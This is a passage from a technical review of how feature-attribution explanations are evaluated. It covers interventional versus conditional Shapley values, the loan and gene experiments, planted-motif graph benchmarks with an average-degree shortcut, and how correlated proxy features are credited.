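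The two sides therefore disagree about features that a model uses but that carry no information about the label by themselves. These include age in the blood pressure model, "kitchen" in a biased BERT, and $x_3$ in the badly fitted model. A developer pruning inputs needs a list of all such features. Clark and colleagues mention a "far-fetched" risk that someone might reject a suitable method because their benchmark, XAI-TRIS, is too strict. This risk is real for the developer, because a method that gave her the full list could lose points on XAI-TRIS for every background pixel the network uses.

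## The view that the right ground truth depends on the purpose

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who prunes a model needs a different explanation from a doctor who reads one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) generalize this point in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that interventional and conditional Shapley values are each useful for some purposes, although the two disagree when features are correlated and some critics saw this as a reason to reject the whole approach. They call interventional values *true to the model* because they reflect how one particular model behaves, and conditional values *true to the data* because they reflect the correlations in the data. They argue that which one a person needs depends on the application, and support this with one experiment about loans and one about genes.

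### A refused loan

When a bank's model turns down an applicant who wants to know what to change, Chen and colleagues think the explanation should describe the model, because the model made the decision. Using a large dataset from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, they trained a logistic regression to predict who would default from details such as each applicant's age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. For every applicant, they ranked the features by interventional Shapley value and again by conditional Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time from the top of each ranking, and recorded the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) after each change.

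Resetting features in the order of their interventional rankings lowered the predicted risk much more than using the conditional rankings. Conditional values give some credit to features that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses, and resetting those features does little or nothing to the prediction.

The direction of this result was certain in advance. In a logistic regression the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the feature's interventional Shapley value. Suppose an applicant's Shapley values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. Resetting the top two features lowers the log odds by 1.5, more than resetting any other pair would. The same reasoning holds for every applicant and any number of reset features, so no ranking could beat the interventional one on this test. The experiment only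 measures how much worse the conditional ranking does on these loans.

The test is also only a rough approximation of what applicants can do. They can't set their age to the average, and taking a better-paid job may change several columns at once, whereas the test changes only one. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues, who define good advice as the smallest set of actions that would change the decision, given a causal model of how the applicant's features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues showed that finding these actions generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data can't provide.

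Another objection from Haufe and colleagues matters more to the bank. Lowering the predicted risk may not lower the real risk, just as treating a symptom may not affect the underlying condition. Suppose people in financial trouble tend to open extra bank accounts, and the model has learned this. An applicant who closes two accounts gets a lower predicted risk but still has the same money problems. Haufe and colleagues write that recommendations of this kind "would be irresponsible to apply to the target itself". The LendingClub experiment records only the model's prediction, so it can't detect this problem. Its result supports the narrower claim that interventional values help someone who wants to change the bank's decision.

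### Forty genes out of a thousand

The other experiment concerns biologists who train a model only to find out which genes determine how a patient's cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene expression (how active each gene is) from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response so that the right answer would be known. To do this, they picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, summed their expression and added random noise.

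They fitted a Lasso model, computed both kinds of Shapley values for many samples, and ranked the genes by the average size of each kind. Then they counted how many of the 40 genes appeared by each position in the two rankings. A random order would put about four of them in the first hundred. Both rankings did better than that, and the conditional one found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

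This happens because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose genes A and B have nearly identical expression, A is one of the 40 and B is not, and Lasso keeps B. The model's predictions then depend on B but not on A. Interventional values give B all the credit, which is correct for this model, but against the answer key B is a false alarm and A is a miss. Conditional values share the credit between them, because either gene's expression helps predict the model's output. A moves up the list and the score improves, even though A's coefficient is zero.

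The model here is a list of coefficients that can be read directly, so it is clear that the benchmark gives the lower score to the attribution that describes the model better. The average size of a gene's interventional value is the size of its coefficient multiplied by how much the gene typically varies. With a deep network, one can often only suspect that a low score reflects the model's choice of features.

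Chen and colleagues then kept the interventional method but replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that also penalises the squares of the coefficients and so tends to spread weight over correlated genes. The interventional ranking now recovered more of the 40, and the whole improvement came from the change of model. A leaderboard based on the Lasso run would have counted the genes that Lasso left out as failures of interventional Shapley values.

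The two ways of finding the genes, conditional values on Lasso and interventional values on Elastic Net, worked about equally well. Chen and colleagues prefer the Elastic Net because tuning and fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This preference weakens their pairing of purposes with methods, because a biologist who follows their advice chooses a model that suits her question, explains it faithfully, and does not need conditional values.

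"True to the data" also blurs the difference between features associated with the label and features in the label rule. Chen and colleagues define it by the correlations in the data but score it against the 40 genes in the rule, so a gene that is only correlated with one of the 40 counts as an error. They justify spreading credit among correlated genes by saying that the biologist is ranking genes for further testing. That is reasonable if a wrongly listed gene leads to one unnecessary laboratory test, while a missing gene may never be tested.

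### Each test favours one method

Each experiment scores the rankings by a quantity that only one of the methods provides. If the gene experiment had measured how far the Lasso prediction moves, on average, when each gene is reset on its own, the interventional ranking would have scored better, for the same algebraic reason as in the loan test. So the experiments show that each method is consistent with the purpose Chen and colleagues assign to it, but they can't show which purpose a benchmark should adopt.

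The gene result was less predictable than the loan result. Conditional values also credit genes that have no part in the label rule but are correlated with genes the model uses, and these could have ranked above the 40. Evidently they didn't in this dataset, where the label was a plain sum. Chen and colleagues compare their methods only with a random order. A ranking by each gene's correlation with the response, which needs no model, would have been a useful addition.

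The argument depends on the premise that the applicant cares about the model and the biologist doesn't. This is a claim about what people want, and it seems right for most applicants and most biologists. Chen and colleagues treat the applicant's purpose as more common, writing that being true to the model is best for "most applications of explainable AI".

Later researchers still use their distinction. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates Shapley attributions from a dataset and a model's predictions, without access to the model, and describes the results as true to the data "by necessity". The method has to give the same attributions to models that make the same predictions on all the available data, as the three X-ray classifiers did. That may be fine for someone studying the disease, but it wouldn't tell an auditor whether the hospital's model reads timestamps.

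### Whether the setting fixes the purpose

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) gives an example in which only the purpose changes. A model outputs $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, and the two features are correlated. In a court, $X_1$ records whether a convict is a repeat offender, $X_2$ is race, and the output is a prediction of reoffending. The convict should be told that race contributed nothing. In a hospital, $X_1$ is a high heart rate, $X_2$ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Michiels and colleagues think obesity deserves some credit in this case, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and with it the predicted risk.

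The function and the data distribution are the same in both places, so neither can determine which explanation is right. But the hospital case depends on obesity affecting heart rate, and a correlation doesn't establish that. Conditional values would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both obesity and the change in heart rate. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal knowledge would be more useful, but they use correlations because that knowledge is often unavailable.

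The court example is open to dispute too. A convict might argue that the police arrest people of one race more often, so the criminal record partly stands in for race. He would want to know how strongly race predicts the output through the record. Michiels and colleagues sensibly report both effects, splitting each conditional value into the effect of setting the input itself and the effect of what that input reveals about the others. In this case, race gets a direct effect of zero and usually a nonzero indirect effect.

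They also object to calling conditional values true only to the data, because these values are calculated from the model's outputs. In the gene experiment, for example, if Lasso drops one of the 40 genes and that gene is independent of all the others taken together, its conditional value is zero, however much it matters to the drug response.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects choosing by context. He shows that for two correlated features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal analyses, one where the first feature affects the second and one where the second affects the first. The method therefore assumes causal effects from correlation alone, and he concludes that people should prefer the interventional version. This is a good objection to the hospital example, but it applies less to a biologist who wants a list of candidates and isn't yet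 claiming that any of them is a cause.

Rozenfeld also assumes that the aim is to find out what caused the model's prediction, which is already a choice of purpose. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise", also insists on causes, but it means causes in the world and takes the target to be "reality itself". A benchmark built on that idea would presumably take its ground truth from the data-generating process.

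The field of application doesn't determine the right ground truth either. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that Aas, Jullum and Løland recommended conditional values for risk management because interventional values test the model on implausible combinations of features. Chen and colleagues recommended interventional values for predicting loan defaults, which is also risk management. A bank's risk officer and a refused applicant can want different things from the same model, so "finance" is too vague a description of a purpose.

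### Writing the target down

If the purpose decides what counts as correct, a study has to state its purpose. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, grouped into three blocks, for anyone who publishes attributions.

| Block | What the study should report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. the model and the output to explain; 2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display; 3. the baseline |
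| The method | 4. the value function; 5. the path or sampling strategy; 6. which axioms hold; 7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
| The evidence | 8. whether the attribution changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised; 9. measures of faithfulness and stability; 10. known failure modes that apply |

For tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation is structural, such as when two columns are functionally related. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional values, leans toward conditional values and warns that interventional ones can mislead when features are highly dependent.

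The checklist would have exposed many of the ambiguities in this debate, especially through item 4, but no item in its question block covers who wants the explanation or what they will do with it. Sarpong and Commey expect readers to judge from the other details whether an attribution suits the user's question. Their sample report shows why this may not be enough. It covers a credit-risk model with 14 input columns, in which income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and item 10 is a warning that interventional Shapley values give too little credit to their joint effect. If the target is the model's use of its inputs, the correlation doesn't make the interventional values wrong. The warning makes sense only for some other target, which the report never names. Sarpong and Commey call the checklist a proposal and "not … a community-ratified standard".

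Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) list three possible targets for the scores in *xplainfi*, an R package. The scores are global and measure how much a model's errors grow without a feature. *Model importance* concerns one fitted model, *learner importance* concerns the training procedure and usually requires refitting the model on many samples, and *data-generating-process importance* concerns the best possible predictor. In the gene example, Lasso might keep gene A in one sample and gene B in the next, so both would matter to the learner although each fitted model uses only one. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that since nobody has the best possible predictor, researchers must approximate it with a strong model, which makes the result very similar to learner importance.

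Other guidance also ties the choice of method to the question. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives the example of a data scientist who predicts daily bike rentals and finds that different methods rank the top features differently. It advises choosing a method based on the type of association between feature and target that she wants to learn about. *Null importance* (2026) attributes many apparent failures of importance methods to a mismatch between the scientific question, the data-generating process and the value function. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that even for a fully specified model, feature importances also depend on the chosen population and value function. Haufe and colleagues want developers to interview users and write formal requirements before designing a method and testing it on suitable ground-truth data.

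Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take the idea furthest. They value an explanation by how much it could improve performance on a specified decision task. They distinguish the most that anyone could gain from it, the part of that gain that people's existing decisions don't already capture, and the actual effect of giving people the explanation. The LendingClub experiment is nearly such a test. The decision is which features to change, and the payoff is a lower predicted risk. If the payoff were repayment of the loan, advice to close bank accounts would score zero in the example above, and the score would reflect Haufe and colleagues' objection. Researchers would still have to choose the payoff, but readers could see the choice and dispute it.

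## Does an accurate model use the planted features?

An accurate network may not use all the planted features, though many designers assume it does. When some features are redundant, meaning they carry the same information about the label, a network can predict the label accurately without using all of them. Designers who want to judge attributions against the model therefore still have to find out which features it uses.

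### Equally accurate models that use different inputs

The simplest case is a duplicated column. Suppose the label is $y=x_1$ and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Then, for any number $a$, the model

$$f_a(x)=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

predicts every label correctly. It uses only $x_1$ if $a=1$ and only $x_2$ if $a=0$, while $a=5$ gives weights of 5 and −4. As with the three X-ray models, more test data from the same source can't reveal the value of $a$.

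The training procedure determines $a$. A penalty on squared weights, $a^2+(1-a)^2$, is smallest at $a=\tfrac12$, so it splits the weight evenly. Lasso's penalty, $|a|+|1-a|$, equals 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so which column gets the weight depends on details of the fitting software. The correlated genes in Chen and colleagues' experiment were a similar case.

Zhang and colleagues define the Rashomon effect as occurring when many models of the same type are equally accurate but use different information. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about the effect under this name in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be common in neural networks, which usually have many more parameters than a task requires.

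Their own network that relied on the edge shapes is a small example. One training image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right. The edge objects differed in position as well as shape, so they were probably the easier cue.

Testing a network on each part of an image separately, as they did, can also distinguish X-ray classifiers that agree on every ordinary image. As before, $\ell$ and $t$ indicate whether an image has a lesion and a timestamp. The table adds two models to the earlier three, one that outputs 1 when either sign is present and one that outputs 1 only when both are. All five output 1 for an ordinary cancer image and 0 for an ordinary healthy one.

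| Model | Lesion alone | Timestamp alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | 1 | 0 |
| $t$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\tfrac12\ell+\tfrac12 t$ | ½ | ½ |
| $\max(\ell,t)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell\, t$ | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' network behaved like the model $t$, with the edge shape in place of the timestamp. The dog-and-bird model that Zhou and colleagues trained behaved more like $\max(\ell,t)$, because it could classify an image from either the animal or the background alone. For a model that computes exactly this maximum, removing only the animal or only the background doesn't change the output. With a blank image as the baseline, the Shapley value of each is one half. Only the background is correct in the benchmark's key, so half of a faithful attribution would be marked wrong.

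That doesn't prove that the benchmark's answer was badly wrong for the dog-and-bird model. Accuracy on one part alone shows that the part is enough for the right answer, but not how much it contributes when both parts are present. Suppose the background adds 10 to the score of the correct class, the animal adds 1, and any score above 0.5 is enough. The network is then accurate on either part alone but gets about 91% of its score from the background. For that network, an answer key that credits only the background would be a reasonable approximation.

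### Counting edges instead of finding houses

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. GNNExplainer was the first explanation method made specifically for these networks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), its developers tested it on randomly generated graphs. They planted small patterns, called motifs, that determined the labels, and checked whether the explainer found them.

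Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) examined four datasets of this kind in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*. The graphs start from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, and the last two columns give the lowest and highest average degree of the graphs in each class.

| Dataset | Class 0 contains | Class 1 contains | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
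|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | a five-node cycle | a house | 2 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | no motif | a 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | a grid or a house | a grid and a house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | a blue house | a green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets the ranges don't overlap, so a single threshold on average degree classifies every graph correctly without finding any motif.

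In BA2Motif, a model could classify the graphs without recognizing the planted motifs. The cycle motif has five nodes and five edges. The house motif, a square with a triangular roof, has five nodes and six edges. Each extra edge raises the degree of two nodes by one, so it raises the average degree of a graph with $N$ nodes by $2/N$. The average degrees of the two classes differ by $0.08=2/25$, which fits graphs of 25 nodes that differ by one edge. A program that labels graphs with 26 edges "house" and graphs with 25 edges "cycle" would classify every graph correctly.

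The same arithmetic explains the other datasets. A connected graph of $N$ nodes needs at least $N-1$ edges. If it has $L$ more than that, its average degree is

$$\frac{2(N-1+L)}{N}=2+\frac{2(L-1)}{N}$$

In BA2grid, the plain graphs have $L=0$ and an average degree that is always below 2, while a grid adds four extra edges and raises the average above 2 at any graph size. In GridHouse, $L$ is 2 or 4 in class 0 and 6 in class 1, and average degree separates the classes only if the graphs are of similar size. A class 1 graph with 40 nodes would have an average degree of 2.25, which is within the range for class 0. Both classes of HouseColors contain houses, so average degree doesn't help distinguish them.

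Average degree is also easy for these networks to compute. Each node in a graph network repeatedly updates a list of numbers by combining it with its neighbours' lists. In all of these datasets except HouseColors, every node starts with the same meaningless value, so after one update a node's total depends only on how many neighbours it has. Averaging these totals over the nodes then gives the average degree, whereas recognising a house takes more steps.

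Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of network. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the graph convolution network (GC) are convolutional, with a separate trained layer for each update. The graph echo state network (GESN) is recursive and repeats one layer whose weights keep their initial random values. Only the parts after that layer are trained. The best model of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

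They then ran attribution methods on the networks and compared the node scores with the motif. Their plausibility measure is the chance that a randomly chosen motif node scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside the motif. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the three datasets with the degree shortcut, the recursive network scored lower than the convolutional ones in nearly every case. Fontanesi and colleagues traced this to average degree and made a second ground truth, which marks every node with more than three neighbours because such nodes push the average towards class 1.

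The table gives the results for BA2Motif under both keys. CAM is a method that reads each node's contribution from the network's final layer.

| Network | Method | Score against the motif | Score against high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
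| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

A benchmark with only the motif key would rate Integrated Gradients as perfect on one accurate network and mediocre on another. The GESN scores are close to what one would get by ranking nodes by their number of neighbours. Take a 25-node graph in which the five house nodes have degrees 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Of the other 20 nodes, 12 have degree 1, four have degree 2, one has degree 3, and three are hubs with degrees 4, 5 and 7. Counting ties as half, each house node of degree 2 beats 14 of the 20 and each of degree 3 beats 16.5. That gives

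$$\frac{2\times14+3\times16.5}{5\times20}=0.775$$

against the house and 1.0 against the hubs. The near-exact match with 0.776 is luck, since the result varies from graph to graph, but it shows how a score that looks fairly good against the motif can come from degree alone.

The GIN scores under Integrated Gradients are consistent with a network that uses the house. If the five house nodes in the example rank first and the hubs are ranked randomly among the rest, the score against the hubs is about 0.39, close to the 0.412 that Fontanesi and colleagues report.

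### How much the graph study proves

Calculating average degrees doesn't depend on any attribution method, so it gives solid evidence that three of the four datasets have a second perfect solution. It is much less certain which network uses which solution. Fontanesi and colleagues found the high-degree solution by studying the attributions, then used the same attributions to confirm that GESN relies on degree. Their conclusion about GESN is therefore only as reliable as the attribution methods, which is a problem for a study that warns against trusting benchmark scores.

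With Integrated Gradients, five of the six convolutional scores on the three datasets also rise under the high-degree key, and GIN's score on GridHouse goes from 0.834 to 1.0. With CAM, five of the six fall, and GIN's score on GridHouse drops from 0.903 to 0.847. The Integrated Gradients scores therefore suggest that GIN counts edges on GridHouse, while the CAM scores suggest that it finds motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the rise to Integrated Gradients, which tends to favour high-degree nodes when the input features are meaningless. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence from Integrated Gradients on GESN.

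GC is harder to interpret because its score on BA2Motif rises with both methods. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks prefer the motifs, but by the reasoning they apply to GESN, GC should be using degree too. A single ranking can score well against both keys. In the example graph, a ranking with the three hubs first and the five house nodes next scores 1.0 against the hubs and 0.85 against the house. GC's CAM scores look similar, at 0.965 and 0.843, so GC may use both degree and the motifs.

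The answer key is questionable too. Its cut-off at degree greater than three is somewhat arbitrary, because a node of degree 3 also raises an average degree near 2. The hubs come from the random base graph, which both classes share, while the edge that distinguishes the classes is inside the house. If a network only counts edges, the right attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an empty graph, each node gets credit in proportion to its degree, so the hubs come first. If it is a cycle graph, all the credit goes to the house's extra edge.

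HouseColors provides some support for the study's conclusion. On this dataset, GESN's attributions closely match the houses, scoring 0.963 with Integrated Gradients and 0.994 with CAM, so these methods can score highly on a recursive network. But HouseColors is the only dataset where the nodes start with meaningful values, their colours, which may make attribution easier. Fontanesi and colleagues also tested only the best model of each kind, so some of the differences they ascribe to architecture may be differences between training runs.

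*DT+GNN* (2022) avoids the circularity by building a graph network from decision trees, whose rules people can read directly. The task was to say whether a graph contains a house or a cycle. The trained model had learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". An answer key that marks the cycle's nodes is therefore wrong for this model on every cycle graph, and it is not clear that any other set of nodes would be right, since the model classifies these graphs by the absence of a house. On Tree-Cycle, another dataset with planted motifs, the model picked out the cycles just by finding nodes connected to nodes of degree 2.

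### Warnings from people who build graph benchmarks

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) had already described several ways in which comparing a graph explanation with a planted answer can go wrong. One involves bias terms, which are constants that a network adds whatever its input. *DT+GNN* explains that if a constant decides the class, the network has used nothing in the input and no node should count as important. Another problem is redundant evidence. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that a good method can look weak if several explanations are valid and the benchmark accepts only one.

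In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) repeat the warning about redundancy and call it "incorrect" to score an explanation against one the network doesn't rely on. They add that an inaccurate network may use a different rationale even if the data have only one correct explanation, and that a trivial baseline, such as choosing random edges, recovers the planted explanation on some benchmarks.

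Their software library, GraphXAI, deals with multiple explanations by giving a method its best score against any of them. If $\zeta$ is the set of acceptable answer masks and $M^p$ is the mask that a method returns, the accuracy is

$$\max_{M^g\in\zeta}\ \frac{|M^g\cap M^p|}{|M^g\cup M^p|}$$

The fraction is the overlap between the two masks divided by everything either one covers. In a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, for instance, a carbon ring with an NH₂ group and one with an NO₂ group both count as correct. This avoids lowering a method's score when the network uses only one of them. But a method that highlights the NH₂ group when the network used the NO₂ group also gets full marks. The wide mask in the X-ray example has the same weakness.

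Agarwal and colleagues also provide a generator, ShapeGGen, and claim that its explanations are unique. It labels each node with the number of motifs within one step of it, minus one. However, it also creates some of each node's features from the label (four of 11 in the standard dataset), so a network could predict at least some labels from a node's own features without using the motifs. ShapeGGen has separate answer masks for nodes, edges and features. Each mask may be unique, but a network does not have to use all three kinds of evidence.

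Agarwal and colleagues made a dataset in which a protected feature, a stand-in for something like gender, is correlated with the label. When they flipped this feature, most methods gave nearly the same explanation, and they concluded that the methods had failed to capture the unfairness. But their measure compares only the two explanations, not the network's predictions. If the network had learned to predict the label from the motifs and the other features, an unchanged explanation would be correct.

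Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, show that scoring explanations against planted features can reward a bad explanation. They built a dataset, MixMotif, in which the type of base graph can be correlated with the planted motif, and used it to train a deliberately biased network. A successful explanation should expose the bias. But the explanations from PGExplainer, a widely used method, matched the motifs about as well for this network as for one trained without the bias. Scored against the motifs, these explanations would look successful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the true explanations for the biased network are unknown, so it is unclear how badly PGExplainer failed.

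Some networks output an explanation with each prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these networks can reach the lowest possible expected error while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the labels. Accuracy is therefore no better a check on these explanations than on planted features. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

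### How to check a particular benchmark

Designers can start by looking for other rules that solve the task, for example by comparing average degree, size and similar statistics across classes. They can also delete the planted features, train a new network on what remains, and see whether it does better than chance. This second test would miss the average-degree shortcut in BA2Motif. Without the five motif nodes, both classes are random graphs of 20 nodes, and average degree no longer separates them because the extra edge was in the house motif.

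*GInX-Eval* removes edges, retrains the network and measures how informative the removed edges were. This can show whether the planted motif is useful for learning the task, but not whether the original network used it. If the data have a redundant feature, the retrained network may switch to it and stay accurate even though the original network relied on the removed edges.

Once designers have found a rival rule, they can make test cases where that rule and the intended one give different labels, then run the trained network on them. This needs no attribution method. For BA2Motif, two kinds of graph would be enough to distinguish a network that detects houses from one that applies a threshold of 2.04 to average degree.

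| Test graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Answer from the house | Answer from average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle graph with one extra edge between distant base nodes | 25 | 26 | 2.08 | Cycle | House |
| A house joined to a much larger base graph | 100 | 101 | 2.02 | House | Cycle |

If a network classifies the first kind as "cycle" and the second as "house", the degree rule can't explain its behaviour. The test is imperfect because the network wasn't trained on such graphs and may respond to them unpredictably. A network that mixes the two rules could also produce different outputs for different graphs. Still, Fontanesi and colleagues could have used the test to check their claim about GESN without relying on Integrated Gradients or CAM.

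Designers can also remove the rival rule from the data. Adding one edge to the base of every cycle graph would give both classes 26 edges, so average degree would no longer distinguish them. But the base graphs contain no triangles, so if the added edges don't create any, a network could still identify the class from the roof alone. A faithful attribution to the roof's three nodes, with the other 22 tied at zero, would score 0.8 against the five-node ground truth.

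Designers still need to check whether the network uses all of the planted feature, which they can do by removing parts of it. Relabelling the data to force the network to rely on the feature, or setting the network's weights by hand, would make some of these tests unnecessary. Otherwise, designers have to repeat the tests for each network they train, since GESN and GIN may well have learned different rules from the same graphs.

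## Should a correlated feature that the model ignores receive credit?

A designer may know exactly which features a model uses, perhaps because the model is simple enough to read. The two common versions of the Shapley value can still give different credit to a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses.

### Where the two versions part

Janzing and colleagues give a small example in which a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. To compute the Shapley values, we need the value function for every group of known features.

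| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$, which equals $x_1$ | ½ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Only the third row differs. Under the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the output. Under the interventional version, $x_1$ comes from its overall distribution whatever $x_2$ is, so the average output stays at ½. Feature $x_2$ joins first in half of the orders and second in the other half, which gives

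$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,(x_1-x_1)=\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac14,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\,(x_1-x_1)=0$$

When $x_1=1$, the output is ½ above its average. The conditional version gives ¼ to each feature, and the interventional version gives the whole ½ to $x_1$.

So the conditional version breaks the sensitivity axiom, which requires zero attribution for an input the model ignores. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which guarantees zero only for a player that never changes the value function. Although the model ignores $x_2$, knowing $x_2$ alone moves the conditional value function from ½ to $x_1$.

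The same split appears with less extreme correlation. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, and let the model be $f=x_2$. Its average output is 0. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected value of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$ under the conditional version and 0 under the interventional one. If $x_2$ is known, the output is $x_2$ under both. Averaging over the two orders gives

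$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12(\rho x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_2-x_2)=\frac{\rho x_1}{2},\qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12(x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_2-\rho x_1)=x_2-\frac{\rho x_1}{2}$$

The interventional values are 0 and $x_2$. Both pairs add up to the output.

### How a benchmark scores the two

Suppose a benchmark's designers planted $x_1$ and made the labels from it, but the trained model uses $x_2$. This can happen even if they check the model's accuracy. If the label records whether $x_1$ is positive and $\rho=0.9$, a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is right $1-\arccos(0.9)/\pi\approx86\%$ of the time, which would pass the 80% threshold in XAI-TRIS.

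At the input $(1,1)$, the conditional values are 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for $x_2$, while the interventional values are 0 and 1. The next table gives the share of attribution assigned to the planted feature, both for this model and for one that did learn $x_1$.

| Model | Conditional score | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|
| $f=x_2$ | 0.45 | 0 |
| $f=x_1$ | 0.55 | 1 |

The benchmark ranks the method that credits an unused input higher when the model is $f=x_2$, and the other method higher when the model is $f=x_1$. The ranking therefore depends on which feature the model happened to learn to use, which the designers may not know. The conditional score barely changes between the two models, and the difference vanishes as $\rho$ approaches 1.

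The input $(1,1)$ also favors the conditional version, because the feature that the model uses still ranks first. At $(1,\,0.4)$ the conditional values are 0.45 for $x_1$ and −0.05 for $x_2$, so the ignored feature, $x_1$, gets nearly all the credit. For positive $\rho$, the ignored feature ranks first whenever $x_2$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_1$, which has probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, or about 36% at $\rho=0.9$. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) drew 500 points with a correlation of 0.85 and explained a model that used one of the two features. The conditional version ranked the other feature first for more than 30% of the points, consistent with the 32% that the formula gives.

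### Body mass index and the search for proxies

Chen and colleagues used data from a United States health survey to predict whether each of 25,535 people would die within five years. The inputs to their linear model were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They computed Shapley values for these features and for body mass index, which they had left out of the model. The interventional value of body mass index was zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features in the model.

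Chen and colleagues see a use for crediting a feature that the model ignores. A lender might remove a sensitive feature such as race from its model, but the model could still depend on race through correlated features. Interventional values would give race zero credit, while conditional values would give it some, which would alert an auditor. They add that there are other ways to find such proxies, including plain correlation analysis.

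Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. They cite Adler and colleagues for the view that a feature's information can be present in a model if the other features predict it. This matters for redlining, where a lender turns down whole neighbourhoods and so rejects people of one race. They place Merrick and Taly on the other side, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

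Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how an owner could exploit the interventional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The retrained model's interventional value for sex was zero, but the conditional values for the two models were similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a model's bias.

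The zero is correct about the sex column, since the second model no longer uses it, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the model treats men and women alike. The auditor could check that more simply by comparing the model's predictions for men and women. Conditional credit doesn't show that anything is wrong either. In a hiring model that uses only lifting ability, sex would receive conditional credit whether or not the job requires lifting.

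The size of the credit is also hard to interpret, because it depends on which features the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a duplicate column. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent fair coins, $A$ and $B$, both show 1, and 0 otherwise. When both show 1, the output is ¾ above its average of ¼, and each coin gets ⅜. If we add a column $C$ that copies $B$ and explain the same predictions with three features, the conditional values become 5/12 for $A$ and 1/6 each for $B$ and $C$.

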